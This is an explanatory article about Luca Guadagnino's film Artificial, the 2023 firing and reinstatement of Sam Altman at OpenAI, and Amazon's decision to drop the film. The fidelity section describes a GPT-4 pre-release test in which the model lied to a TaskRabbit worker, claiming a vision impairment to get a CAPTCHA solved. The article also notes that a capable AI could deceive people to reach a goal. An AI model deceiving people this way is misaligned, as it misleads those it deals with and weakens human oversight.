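# Artificial: Luca Guadagnino's film about Sam Altman and the 2023 OpenAI boardroom crisis

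## What is Artificial about, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

*Artificial* is a 2026 comedy drama about the artificial-intelligence company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board fired in November 2023 and reinstated five days later. Luca Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, made it from a screenplay by Simon Rich. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, and Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who led the effort to remove him. Monica Barbaro plays Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and Cooper Hoffman plays Greg Brockman, its president. Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, and Mark Rylance plays Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who taught Sutskever. According to Screen Daily, Neon took over the film after Amazon MGM dropped it. Neon releases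 it in the United States on 25 December 2026.

The smaller parts are harder to identify before release. Jason Schwartzman plays someone named Zeke, whose identity puzzled Kornits (2026), in *Trailer*. Mann (2026), in *Artificial*, says Chris O'Dowd chairs a 2014 meeting at Google's headquarters where Sutskever and Hinton disagree about how soon machines might match people. The roles of Cooper Koch, Zosia Mamet and Billie Lourd remain unclear. It is also unclear whether the film includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, describes a climactic showdown between Altman, Sutskever and the board but mentions neither woman.

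Accounts of the firing constantly refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI safety. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and OpenAI's stated goal is to build it. AI safety is work and argument aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction.

### Why the board could fire its chief executive

Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Brockman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its research soon needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment but capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. Microsoft became the largest investor, putting in about $10 billion in cash and computing credits in 2023 alone.

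In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can expect to lose their seats if they dismiss a successful chief executive against the shareholders' wishes. OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors answered to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence to the company's technology did not cover AGI systems. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority could also dismiss the chief executive.

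At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three of them left during the year: the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Six remained:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
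- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University

These departures reduced the board from nine members to six, so a majority required four votes instead of five. The four members who acted against Altman were Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

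### The five days

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the directors dismissed Altman over a video call. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix and learned of the decision only minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman soon afterwards in a separate call. The board then announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair but wanted to keep as an employee, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had almost no notice of these events.

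By Saturday a campaign to reverse the decision was under way. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that Altman ran his side of it from his house in San Francisco, with help from Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the communications consultant Chris Lehane. He insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital also wanted him back. The board agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then let the deadline pass. That weekend it also approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, about an arrangement that might have merged the two companies, but he declined.

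On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was now planning to rehire them both. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two other candidates reportedly turned down the job.

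The staff reacted badly to Shear's appointment. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed, including Sutskever. He wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Brockman's wife, Anna, had pleaded with him in person to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding. Three directors were left defending the decision against the company's largest investor, nearly all of its employees, and Sutskever, who had brought them much of the case for it.

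The people who signed the letter had not seen the board's evidence, so the letter was not a verdict on its charges. They had other reasons to sign. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing put that sale at risk. Toner later said that many employees also feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman. The letter does show that the board could do little with its legal power once the staff could leave together for Microsoft.

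The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman formally returned the next day. Morris (2025) reports in *Amazon's MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on an interim board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair and the economist Lawrence Summers as the third member. Altman also made concessions. He accepted an investigation into his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman got a board seat back. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

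### Why did the board do it?

There have been two competing explanations for Altman's firing ever since. One is that the directors could not rely on what he told them and that senior colleagues found him manipulative. The other is that he was releasing and selling AI faster than the directors thought safe.

Most of the direct evidence supports the account about trust. The board's announcement gave a lack of candour as the only reason for firing Altman. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business or safety practices, but to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Shear, who had asked about the reasons before taking the job, wrote that the board did not fire Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither man had taken part in the vote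 and both needed to calm the company, so their statements should carry only moderate weight.

Toner did take part, and she gave a much fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had come to the board with screenshots and complaints of "psychological abuse". She argued that each incident might have had an innocent explanation, but that together they left the directors unable to believe him.

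Much of the written case against Altman came from Sutskever. He testified in a deposition that he compiled a 52-page memo on Altman at the request of the independent directors (those who did not work for the company). He began the memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. *The New Yorker*, which described the material in April 2026, put it at about 70 pages of messages, documents and photographs. The memo is strong evidence of what information the directors had when they voted, but weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever conceded under questioning that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Sutskever may also have had a grievance, since Altman had reduced his role at the company that October.

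The evidence for a dispute over safety is more circumstantial. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team named Superalignment, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever, who led the move against Altman, therefore helped run a safety team with a serious complaint about resources, but this doesn't show that the complaint was why four directors voted as they did. Most of what has come out about the team's treatment also dates from after the firing.

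Altman and Toner also quarreled over a paper that she and two co-authors published in October 2023 on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. They contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which in their view had sped up a race between companies, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper could hurt OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company. Toner said that Altman then told other directors things that were untrue in order to push her off the board, which is again an accusation about honesty. The episode therefore supports the second explanation less than the paper's focus on safety might suggest.

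Other reports from the time tie the firing to the pace of OpenAI's business. The journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath traced it to unease about Altman's commercial strategy, which they said came to a head when he announced customised versions of ChatGPT at a developers' conference eleven days earlier. Reuters reported that staff had warned the board in a letter about a research project called Q*, which aimed to improve mathematical reasoning. A source told *The Verge* that the board had received no such letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Q* is probably the explanation with the least evidence.

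The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Altman had agreed to, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

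Toner's account contradicts this less than it seems to, even though safety comes up throughout her complaints. A director can have no objection to a product and still be alarmed to learn that the chief executive misdescribed how the company had checked it. In 2025, for example, Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had said OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the internal safety board to review a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but that the company's top lawyer denied having said so when Murati asked him. An incident like that is both a failure of candour and a safety problem. It mattered more at OpenAI than it would have elsewhere, because the directors' job was to judge whether the company was developing AGI safely, and they depended on Altman for much of what they knew.

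Distrust was most likely the immediate cause of Altman's firing, and safety was probably one of the main subjects on which the directors distrusted him. There is less evidence for the popular account that cautious directors stopped a reckless product launch. No director who voted to fire him has named a product they were trying to block.

Toner and WilmerHale still disagree about whether Altman's conduct justified dismissal, and outsiders have little way to tell who is right. According to *The New Yorker*, WilmerHale produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed that. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the question either. Sutskever testified under oath, but Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety, and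 on 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

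## How was the film made, and why did Amazon drop it?

Simon Rich was writing about OpenAI's technology more than a year before the boardroom crisis. Cheshire reports that, at a Q&A after the New York premiere, Rich said he had been concerned about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. The friend is almost certainly Dan Selsam, a computer scientist who has known Rich since they were toddlers and later worked at OpenAI.

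In June 2022 Rich described one of Selsam's demonstrations in a comic essay for *The New Yorker*, "The New Poem-Making Machinery", which Althouse (2022) excerpted. The two were groomsmen at a friend's wedding, and before the ceremony Selsam got out a laptop and let the others try one of OpenAI's language models. They asked for a poem about robots in the style of Philip Larkin. The model produced one in under a second, and it was so convincing that they searched the internet for the original. Selsam had told Rich a few years earlier that machines would soon surpass people, but Rich, by his own account, had nodded along and then forgotten the conversation.

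The model was code-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT with a much less guarded style. Rich kept prompting it for poems, including poems about itself, along with the groom, a farmer named Josh Morgenthau, and another groomsman, the journalist Brent Katz. In 2023 the three presented the results in *I am Code* as the model's autobiography in verse. Selsam had helped compile the poems in *The New Yorker* but is not one of the book's editors, who wrote that he feared for his professional reputation once they began to treat the model as an author.

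That August, while Hollywood's writers were on strike, Rich published an essay in *Time*, *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares*. He said that Selsam had shown him unreleased programs that frightened him, partly because they kept generating text about murdering humans and partly because they might take his job. He thought ChatGPT was bad at jokes because OpenAI had deliberately trained it to be predictable and unthreatening. He predicted that AI would be able to beat any writer in a blind test in about five years. When Zinoman (2024) interviewed him a year later for *If Artificial Intelligence is coming for comedy writers, Simon Rich is ready*, he said four years, which still meant roughly 2028.

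The murderous talk in the poems is weak evidence of danger. A language model continues text in the style of its training data, which includes a lot of fiction about killer robots, and the editors picked the poems they found most striking. In the *New Yorker* essay, Rich described about 90% of the output as boring, repetitive or plagiarised. He told Zinoman that he knew little about AI but had been "processing it emotionally" for several years longer than most people. Still, Rich started writing the film with a firm belief that AI is dangerous, and he got much of that belief from someone inside OpenAI.

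He also told Zinoman that thinking about AI had made him less inclined to write screenplays, because he expected studios to eventually give that work to a chatbot. Less than a year later, the press reported on his screenplay about OpenAI.

### The production

Guadagnino joined after Rich had written the script. *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Delayed to 2027* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that he had been preparing *Sgt. Rock*, a comic-book film with Colin Farrell, and when that fell through he looked for something he could make quickly. News of *Artificial* came out in early June 2025. When Morris wrote about it on 9 June, nobody had signed a deal, and Garfield was only the leading contender to play Altman. Rich and Guadagnino produced the film with David Heyman, Jeffrey Clifford and Jennifer Fox.

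Garfield's casting became official in mid-July, and filming began on 30 July in Dolores Park in San Francisco. The production then moved to Turin, in northern Italy, and finished in October. Rylance joined the cast during filming, in September. Malik Hassan Sayeed was the cinematographer, and Damon Albarn, the singer of the British band Blur, wrote the score, his first for Guadagnino. The regional government of Emilia-Romagna, also in northern Italy, gave the film some support.

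*The New York Times* reported that Amazon MGM spent around $40 million on the film and tested it in four markets, according to GeekWire.

### How the film changed hands

Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership in February 2026, four months after shooting ended, and Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire reports that they also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement for OpenAI to run its software in Amazon's data centres. The companies planned to build products together, and ScreenCrush quotes their plan for a system that would let Amazon's cloud customers build AI agents on OpenAI's models.

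In early May, Ruimy relayed a report from Page Six Hollywood that Amazon MGM had moved the film from autumn 2026 to early 2027. The reported reason was that *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's sequel to *The Social Network*, was due in October and was also about ruthless technology billionaires. Garfield had played one of Facebook's founders in *The Social Network*, so comparisons between Guadagnino's film and Sorkin's would have been hard to avoid.

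The newsletter Puck first reported in mid-June that Amazon was dropping *Artificial*, and Amazon confirmed it on Friday 19 June. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* puts the decision four months after the OpenAI deal, and Screen Daily puts it several months after. Some accounts wrongly give the gap as only days, which would make it much easier to believe that the deal directly triggered the decision.

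The talent agency CAA showed the film privately to other distributors. Netflix, A24, Focus Features and Clockwork, a Warner Bros. label, all turned it down, according to a *Variety* report relayed by The Peoples Movies' *Guadagnino “Unsurprised” At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*. The streaming and distribution company Mubi seemed for a while to be the most likely buyer, but it also passed. On 30 June, eleven days after Amazon's statement, Neon acquired the worldwide rights. Neon is a much smaller company, best known for releasing the best picture Oscar winners *Parasite* and *Anora*. Trinick puts the price at an estimated $20 million. If that figure and the reported budget are both right, Neon paid about half what the film cost to make.

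### Why did Amazon drop it?

Amazon has given no real explanation. Its spokesperson expressed respect for Guadagnino and said the film "will be better served if it were released by a different studio". The statement doesn't mention OpenAI, the film's quality or its prospects.

Puck gave the most specific account, reporting that Mike Hopkins, who runs Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, watched a cut, found it darker than the script Amazon had bought, and decided to let the film go. *Amazon Dumps Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie* (Young, 2026) notes that the complaint about tone came from a source familiar with Amazon's thinking. Such a source has an obvious reason to prefer an artistic explanation to a commercial conflict of interest. Engadget's *Amazon won't release Sam Altman biopic focused on OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis* cites a *Variety* report that Amazon had every version of the script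 before Guadagnino joined and hurried the film into production. Amazon therefore knew the story and whom it was about. Puck's account could still be right, because a director can use performance, editing and music to make a film much darker than its script suggests.

Amazon may also have had commercial doubts, though it hasn't cited any. The studio had already moved the film once to avoid a competitor, and *After the Hunt*, its previous film with Guadagnino, did poorly at the box office in late 2025. At least five other companies declined to buy *Artificial*, even though none of them had just put $50 billion into OpenAI, as Amazon had. Their refusals are hard to interpret, because they may have disliked the price, had no room in their schedules, or been nervous about offending Altman themselves.

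The test screenings give this explanation little support. *Variety* reported that several of them were received very positively. Later coverage often adds that test audiences liked Altman and Musk least. But ScreenCrush quotes the claim as being that audiences "would" like these characters the least, and The Decoder attributes the claim that they did poorly to an insider, so this is one person's description of the film, not a published test result. Even if audiences did dislike the two men, that would not be much of a commercial problem, since people often enjoy films about characters they dislike, and it would be awkward mainly for a company in business with one of them.

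Most commentators thought the real reason was Amazon's deal with OpenAI. The A.V. Club's *Luca Guadagnino's Artificial will make world premiere at NYFF* presumes that Amazon didn't want to offend Altman. Matthew Belloni, who broke the story at Puck, suggested that Amazon might not want to provoke someone so powerful, with close ties to the Trump White House. *Variety* reported a personal relationship between Altman and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. According to The Next Web's *Amazon has dropped its nearly finished Sam Altman film*, the investment, the friendship and the unflattering portrait together make the decision hard to explain as routine business, even though studios regularly drop films for ordinary reasons.

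All of this is inference from circumstances. The investment, the dates and Amazon's statement are on the record. The account of Hopkins watching a cut comes from unnamed sources, and there is no public evidence that Altman or anyone else at OpenAI asked Amazon to do anything. The Playlist's *‘Artificial’: Amazon Dumps Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie* calls the decision corrupt but concedes that nothing proves such pressure. It argues more convincingly that Amazon's executives needed no pressure, because they could see for themselves where the company's interests lay.

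The timing doesn't clearly favor either explanation. If the investment alone had made the film unacceptable, Amazon could have dropped it in February, yet it was reportedly still planning a release in May. But a studio that dislikes the tone of a cut would normally ask for another edit before giving up a $40 million film, and the filmmakers' reported shock suggests they had not had a long argument over changes.

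The explanations about tone and about OpenAI are probably connected. When Amazon took on the project in 2025, its big AI investment was in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and a harsh film about Altman would have done Amazon little harm. By June 2026, the same film was an attack on the head of a company in which Amazon had invested $50 billion. Hopkins may have sincerely found the cut too dark, but the deal gave him a much stronger reason to care. The film's whole budget was also less than a tenth of one per cent of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Internal messages could show which reason mattered more, but none have come out.

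### What Guadagnino said

*The New York Times* reported that the decision "shocked the filmmakers", while other outlets called Guadagnino unsurprised. "Unsurprised" was headline writers' description of his comments on the Italian talk show *Otto e mezzo* about a week after the news. When the host, Lilli Gruber, asked why anyone saw the film as dangerous, he replied that he could not say much while the matter was unresolved, but that these were "industrial policies that are certainly not new". The two accounts are compatible, because a director can be shocked to lose his distributor and still think that companies have always behaved this way. He also had good reason to be careful while the film still needed a buyer. ANI's *Guadagnino's OpenAI Film 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon* (2026) also reported a comparison with CBS, the American network that dropped a miniseries about Ronald Reagan in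 2003.

In the same interview, Guadagnino took a very different view of AI from Rich's. He said he cared more about how people were using AI tools to change society and the identity of the United States and the world than about the technology itself, which he described as a flawed and not especially sophisticated gadget that would probably improve. As an example, he recalled watching silent self-driving cars pass homeless people and people under the influence of fentanyl during the shoot in San Francisco. He called it the perfect image for the film's theme.

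Rich fears that AI could kill people, so his subject is AI safety. Guadagnino sounds more interested in wealth, power and what kind of place Silicon Valley has become. Their interviews don't make clear which of these concerns dominates the finished film. Garfield said on *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* that he stopped using ChatGPT immediately after the shoot, as Welch (2026) reported in September in *Andrew Garfield Immediately Stopped Using ChatGPT After 'Artificial' Shoot*.

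### The release

Neon gave the film a prominent launch, though it had earlier seemed likely to avoid the usual festival publicity. In July, *Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial Movie Gets Another Release Twist After Amazon Scandal* (Tomar, 2026) cited a Deadline report that the film might play at some festivals but without red-carpet premieres or press junkets. The film had its world premiere on 5 October in the main programme of the New York Film Festival, followed by a gala screening at the London Film Festival on 11 October. It has since played at the Marrakech festival.

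Neon will open *Artificial* in selected US cinemas on 25 December and expand to a wide release in January 2027, according to ABC Audio (2026). A limited release lets a film qualify for that year's awards before the distributor pays for a national campaign, and Cheshire describes the Christmas date as an Oscar strategy. The date is also slightly earlier than Amazon had planned, but more than two months after the scheduled opening of Sorkin's sequel.

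As of 18 November, the film was still due for release at Christmas (Heath, 2026, *New 'Artificial' trailer*). On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Neon released another trailer, which wished the chatbot a happy birthday (Welch, 2026, *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of ‘Artificial’ Release*). The poster contains the kind of mistakes AI image generators make, but the illustrator Mike Thompson created all of it himself.

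The film will open in British and Irish cinemas on 22 January 2027, according to *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date* (Hibbs, 2026). Cinemaitaliano reported on 2 December that I Wonder Pictures will release it in Italy on 3 February, after previews in the original English from 18 to 20 January.

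## How does the film portray the dispute over AI safety, and how close is it to the record?

Until *Artificial* opens on 25 December, the only public evidence of its content is festival reviews, the trailers of September and November 2026, and interviews. Reviewers largely agree that Sutskever is the protagonist, not Altman, and that the film portrays the dispute over AI safety by showing him slowly lose trust in Altman, who recruited him. Most of the big events in the plot happened. The filmmakers change more about who did what and why, and several of those changes favour Sutskever at Altman's expense.

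### The plot

The film covers twenty years and reaches the five days of November 2023 only near the end. Early coverage, such as Tech Times UK's *Sam Altman's AI Doomsday Fears Come to Life in 'Artificial'* (2026), made the film sound narrower by putting those days at its centre.

The film's account begins in Toronto in 2003, when the 17-year-old Sutskever walks into Hinton's university office. According to Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he barely says hello before erasing Hinton's calculations from the chalkboard to put up his own. Hinton is not very impressed at first, but the two end up working together. Hinton turns down a higher offer for their early research from the Chinese company Baidu because he fears the research would be used in weapons, according to Bautista (2026) in *Reviews*. The pair sell their startup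 to Google for $44 million, according to ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026).

At Google, Sutskever feels unappreciated. He believes AGI could arrive very soon, while Hinton insists it is decades away. Altman, with Musk's help, persuades Sutskever to co-found OpenAI. Over dinner, Altman strokes his hand and praises his vision. On a hike, Altman tells him that engineers could build the Golden Gate Bridge only once they knew how to make long enough cables, and promises that OpenAI will make the cables for the future.

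The company grows quickly. Musk leaves, and Altman courts Microsoft by chatting about cricket with Nadella in an expensive restaurant. Murati joins, and Dario Amodei leaves to found Anthropic. When the staff find evidence that ChatGPT has lied to complete a task, Sutskever wants to warn the public. His colleagues fear a panic, but none occurs. He grows more uneasy as the nonprofit pursues commercial products, and Bautista presents the attempt to remove Altman as the result.

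The climax is a confrontation between Altman, Sutskever and the board, after which Altman regains control of the company. Reviewers have not revealed the final scene. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, compares Sutskever's mood towards the end to *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Wales would have liked to see more of the events of 2023.

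### How the characters carry the argument

According to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026), the film's Hinton keeps Sutskever's ambition in check because he wants the technology shown to be safe first. The two men think of their creation as a kind of Pinocchio, a puppet that starts as a tool under human control but can aim to become a real boy if it is honest, good and useful. They disagree about when AGI will arrive, which affects how practical Hinton's caution seems. If AGI is decades away, researchers have time to establish that it is safe before they build it, but someone who expects it tomorrow will find that advice much harder to follow.

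In the film, Sutskever starts out believing that AI will make the world better and is frustrated that so few people believe him, so Altman wins him over easily. Later he becomes frightened of his own work. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, describes him as torn between that fear and his loyalty to his colleagues. He is also unable to lie. At a company retreat he burns an effigy to urge the staff to build AI that helps humanity, but their chants of "Feel the AGI!" drown him out.

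Altman wins people over by working out what each of them wants to hear, and never seems to win the argument about safety on its merits. Adams has him leading the whole company in the "Feel the AGI!" chant around campfires and at parties, as if he were building a cult. When Musk and Amodei leave, he says that everyone should do what they are most comfortable with and avoids discussing why they left.

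The November trailer makes Altman look both reckless and bored. *Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'* (Strange, 2026) describes a scene in which his team begs him to take AI safety more seriously while he plays the mobile game Candy Crush and barely listens. In another scene, he protests that he is not a scientist. The scenes suggest that the person with the most power over the technology neither understands it nor wants to hear from those who do.

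The September teaser is set largely in Altman's compound. He walks through a security gate and opens his laptop in a dim room lined with assault weapons (Strange, 2026, *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal*). The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* reports that Altman talks of opening "Pandora's Box" and promises that countries will fall and industries will collapse. The weapons imply that he is preparing to survive a disaster he may help cause.

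The teaser is a poor guide to the film's tone. Albergotti (2026) complained in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* that the teaser turned a startup story into a Bond film, but people who have seen the finished film describe something much funnier. Adams compares it to a teen comedy, and Cheshire found that it predicts neither utopia nor dystopia and doesn't come across as an indictment of the industry.

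Jason Schwartzman plays Zeke, a disillusioned PhD and the film's pessimist about AI. He warns Sutskever that governments and corporations might use AI to control people, or that AI might become humanity's master and keep people as a source of energy. No prominent figure in OpenAI's history has that name, so he is probably fictional or a composite.

The other participants in the dispute get much less attention. Murati opposes Altman's preference for profit over safety, but Wales left the film with no real idea what she or Brockman did at the company. The film includes Amodei's departure, but reviewers say little about his reasons. The board seems to act mainly as a group with ethical concerns that Altman doesn't share.

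### Which dangers does the film explain?

Loss of control gets the most attention. Wales, who does not use ChatGPT and found much of the technical talk hard to follow, still understood that OpenAI's staff could not control their AI, that it was becoming smarter than people, and that it could manipulate them and spread misinformation. The scene about ChatGPT lying is a good way to introduce the problem. An AI system could deceive people without hating them, simply because deception would help it reach a goal, and a more capable system would be better at it and harder to catch.

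The film also covers the concentration of power, through Zeke's first warning and through Altman and Musk. Belloni, who read the script, said its message was that these men "could potentially end the world", according to Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* (2026). That may describe the script better than the finished film, because unnamed sources in *Explosive OpenAI film features unsympathetic portrayal of Sam Altman* (2026) said the script changed significantly once Guadagnino started working on it.

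The film seems to explain less about the race between companies. Amodei founds a competitor, but reviewers don't describe any scene that shows why competition is itself a safety problem. Each company may cut its testing short because it expects its rivals to do the same. If the film omits this, it also omits one of the better explanations for Altman's hurry. A chief executive has a reason besides greed to move fast if he thinks a less careful rival will otherwise develop the technology first.

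The film also shows little of OpenAI's own argument for releasing its products early. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that society would adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden leap, and that developers would learn about the risks from real use. Critics can reply that this reasoning conveniently supports whatever a company wants to sell. But it is still a position on safety, and viewers who see Altman only playing Candy Crush would not know he had one.

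Reviewers also don't mention the Superalignment team, whose shortage of computing power would have been a concrete grievance to show on screen. The A.V. Club says the science comes second to the human drama, which may explain the omission.

### How close is it to the record?

*The Hollywood Reporter* called the film "notably faithful" and at times dutifully chronological, as quoted in mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026). That seems right about the order of events but too generous about some scenes. In the comparisons below, "documented" means a participant or a major news organisation has described the event. "Condensed" means the event happened, but the filmmakers simplified it, merged it with something else or attributed it to another person. "Invented" means there is no public evidence for it.

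Sutskever's first meeting with Hinton is documented, and he was about as blunt in it as he is on screen, though the chalkboard looks invented. Hinton told the interviewer Joel Hellermark in 2024 that Sutskever knocked on his office door one Sunday and said he had spent the summer cooking fries and would rather work in Hinton's lab. Hinton gave him a paper on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Sutskever came back and asked why Hinton didn't hand the result to a better optimisation method, a question Hinton said took him years to think through.

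The film condenses the sale to Google, which Cade Metz describes in his 2021 book *Genius Makers*. The company, DNNresearch, consisted of Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students. Reviewers of the film don't mention Krizhevsky. In December 2012 the three auctioned the company from a hotel at Lake Tahoe, and Google, Baidu, Microsoft and the London company DeepMind bid for it. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, although he could probably have got more, because he wanted to work at Google. The weapons motive may come from elsewhere in his life, since he moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly because he disliked military funding of AI research.

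The film also condenses the history of the field by having Hinton insist on safety early on, which may be its most misleading change to that history. Hinton did worry about misuse in 2015, when he told *The New Yorker* that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, but that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He became a leading voice on the danger of losing control of AI only in 2023, when he left Google and said he no longer thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away. The film's Hinton seems to hold something close to these later views a decade early, which makes Sutskever's impatience look like a refusal to listen to his teacher.

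The film also condenses the founding of OpenAI. Altman did court Sutskever over dinner, but it was a group dinner at a Menlo Park hotel in the summer of 2015, and Musk and Brockman were there too. Brockman did much of the recruiting that followed. Musk has long said that he persuaded Sutskever to join, and that this ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. The film has good reason to give Altman most of the credit for winning Sutskever over, because it has to establish one central relationship, but according to the record at least three people played a part.

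ChatGPT's lie in the film probably comes from a test of GPT-4, a later model, before its release in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, were checking whether the model could acquire resources on its own. With their help, it asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI itself described the episode in its report on the model's risks. If this is the source, the film condensed the events, and the company was more open about them than Sutskever's nervous colleagues are in the film.

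The "Feel the AGI!" chant and the effigy are both documented, but the film changes who was responsible for them. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that Sutskever led employees in the chant at a company holiday party. They also reported that he commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that doesn't pursue the goals people intend, and burned it at a leadership retreat. Sutskever was therefore both the company's most fervent believer in AGI and one of the people most afraid of it. The film keeps his fear but gives most of his fervour to Altman. This makes the dispute easier to follow, but it hides how closely the two attitudes were linked at OpenAI, where people were afraid in large part because they expected AGI soon.

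The film's portrayal of Altman's attitude to safety draws on real complaints about his conduct, including one that he misdescribed the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but the Candy Crush scene appears to be made up. Altman also has a long record of public statements about the danger of AI. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models. His critics can argue that he talked about safety constantly and then put other things first, which is a more serious charge than being bored by it and easier to support.

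Altman's preparations for catastrophe are documented, but the film's compound exaggerates them. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. Tech Times UK notes that he and his friends discussed an AI attack among other scenarios, but it found no evidence that he owns the shelter in the trailer. In 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he had some reinforced basements but nothing he would call a bunker.

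### What the choice of hero does to the firing

Sutskever is a reasonable choice of protagonist because he did more than anyone else to build the written case against Altman. *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes the film's Sutskever as a hero who struggles almost single-handedly against a dangerous tide. But he had only one of the four votes, and the other directors and Murati all contributed to the case. Attributing the firing to one man's conscience makes it look more like a personal rebellion than a board doing its job.

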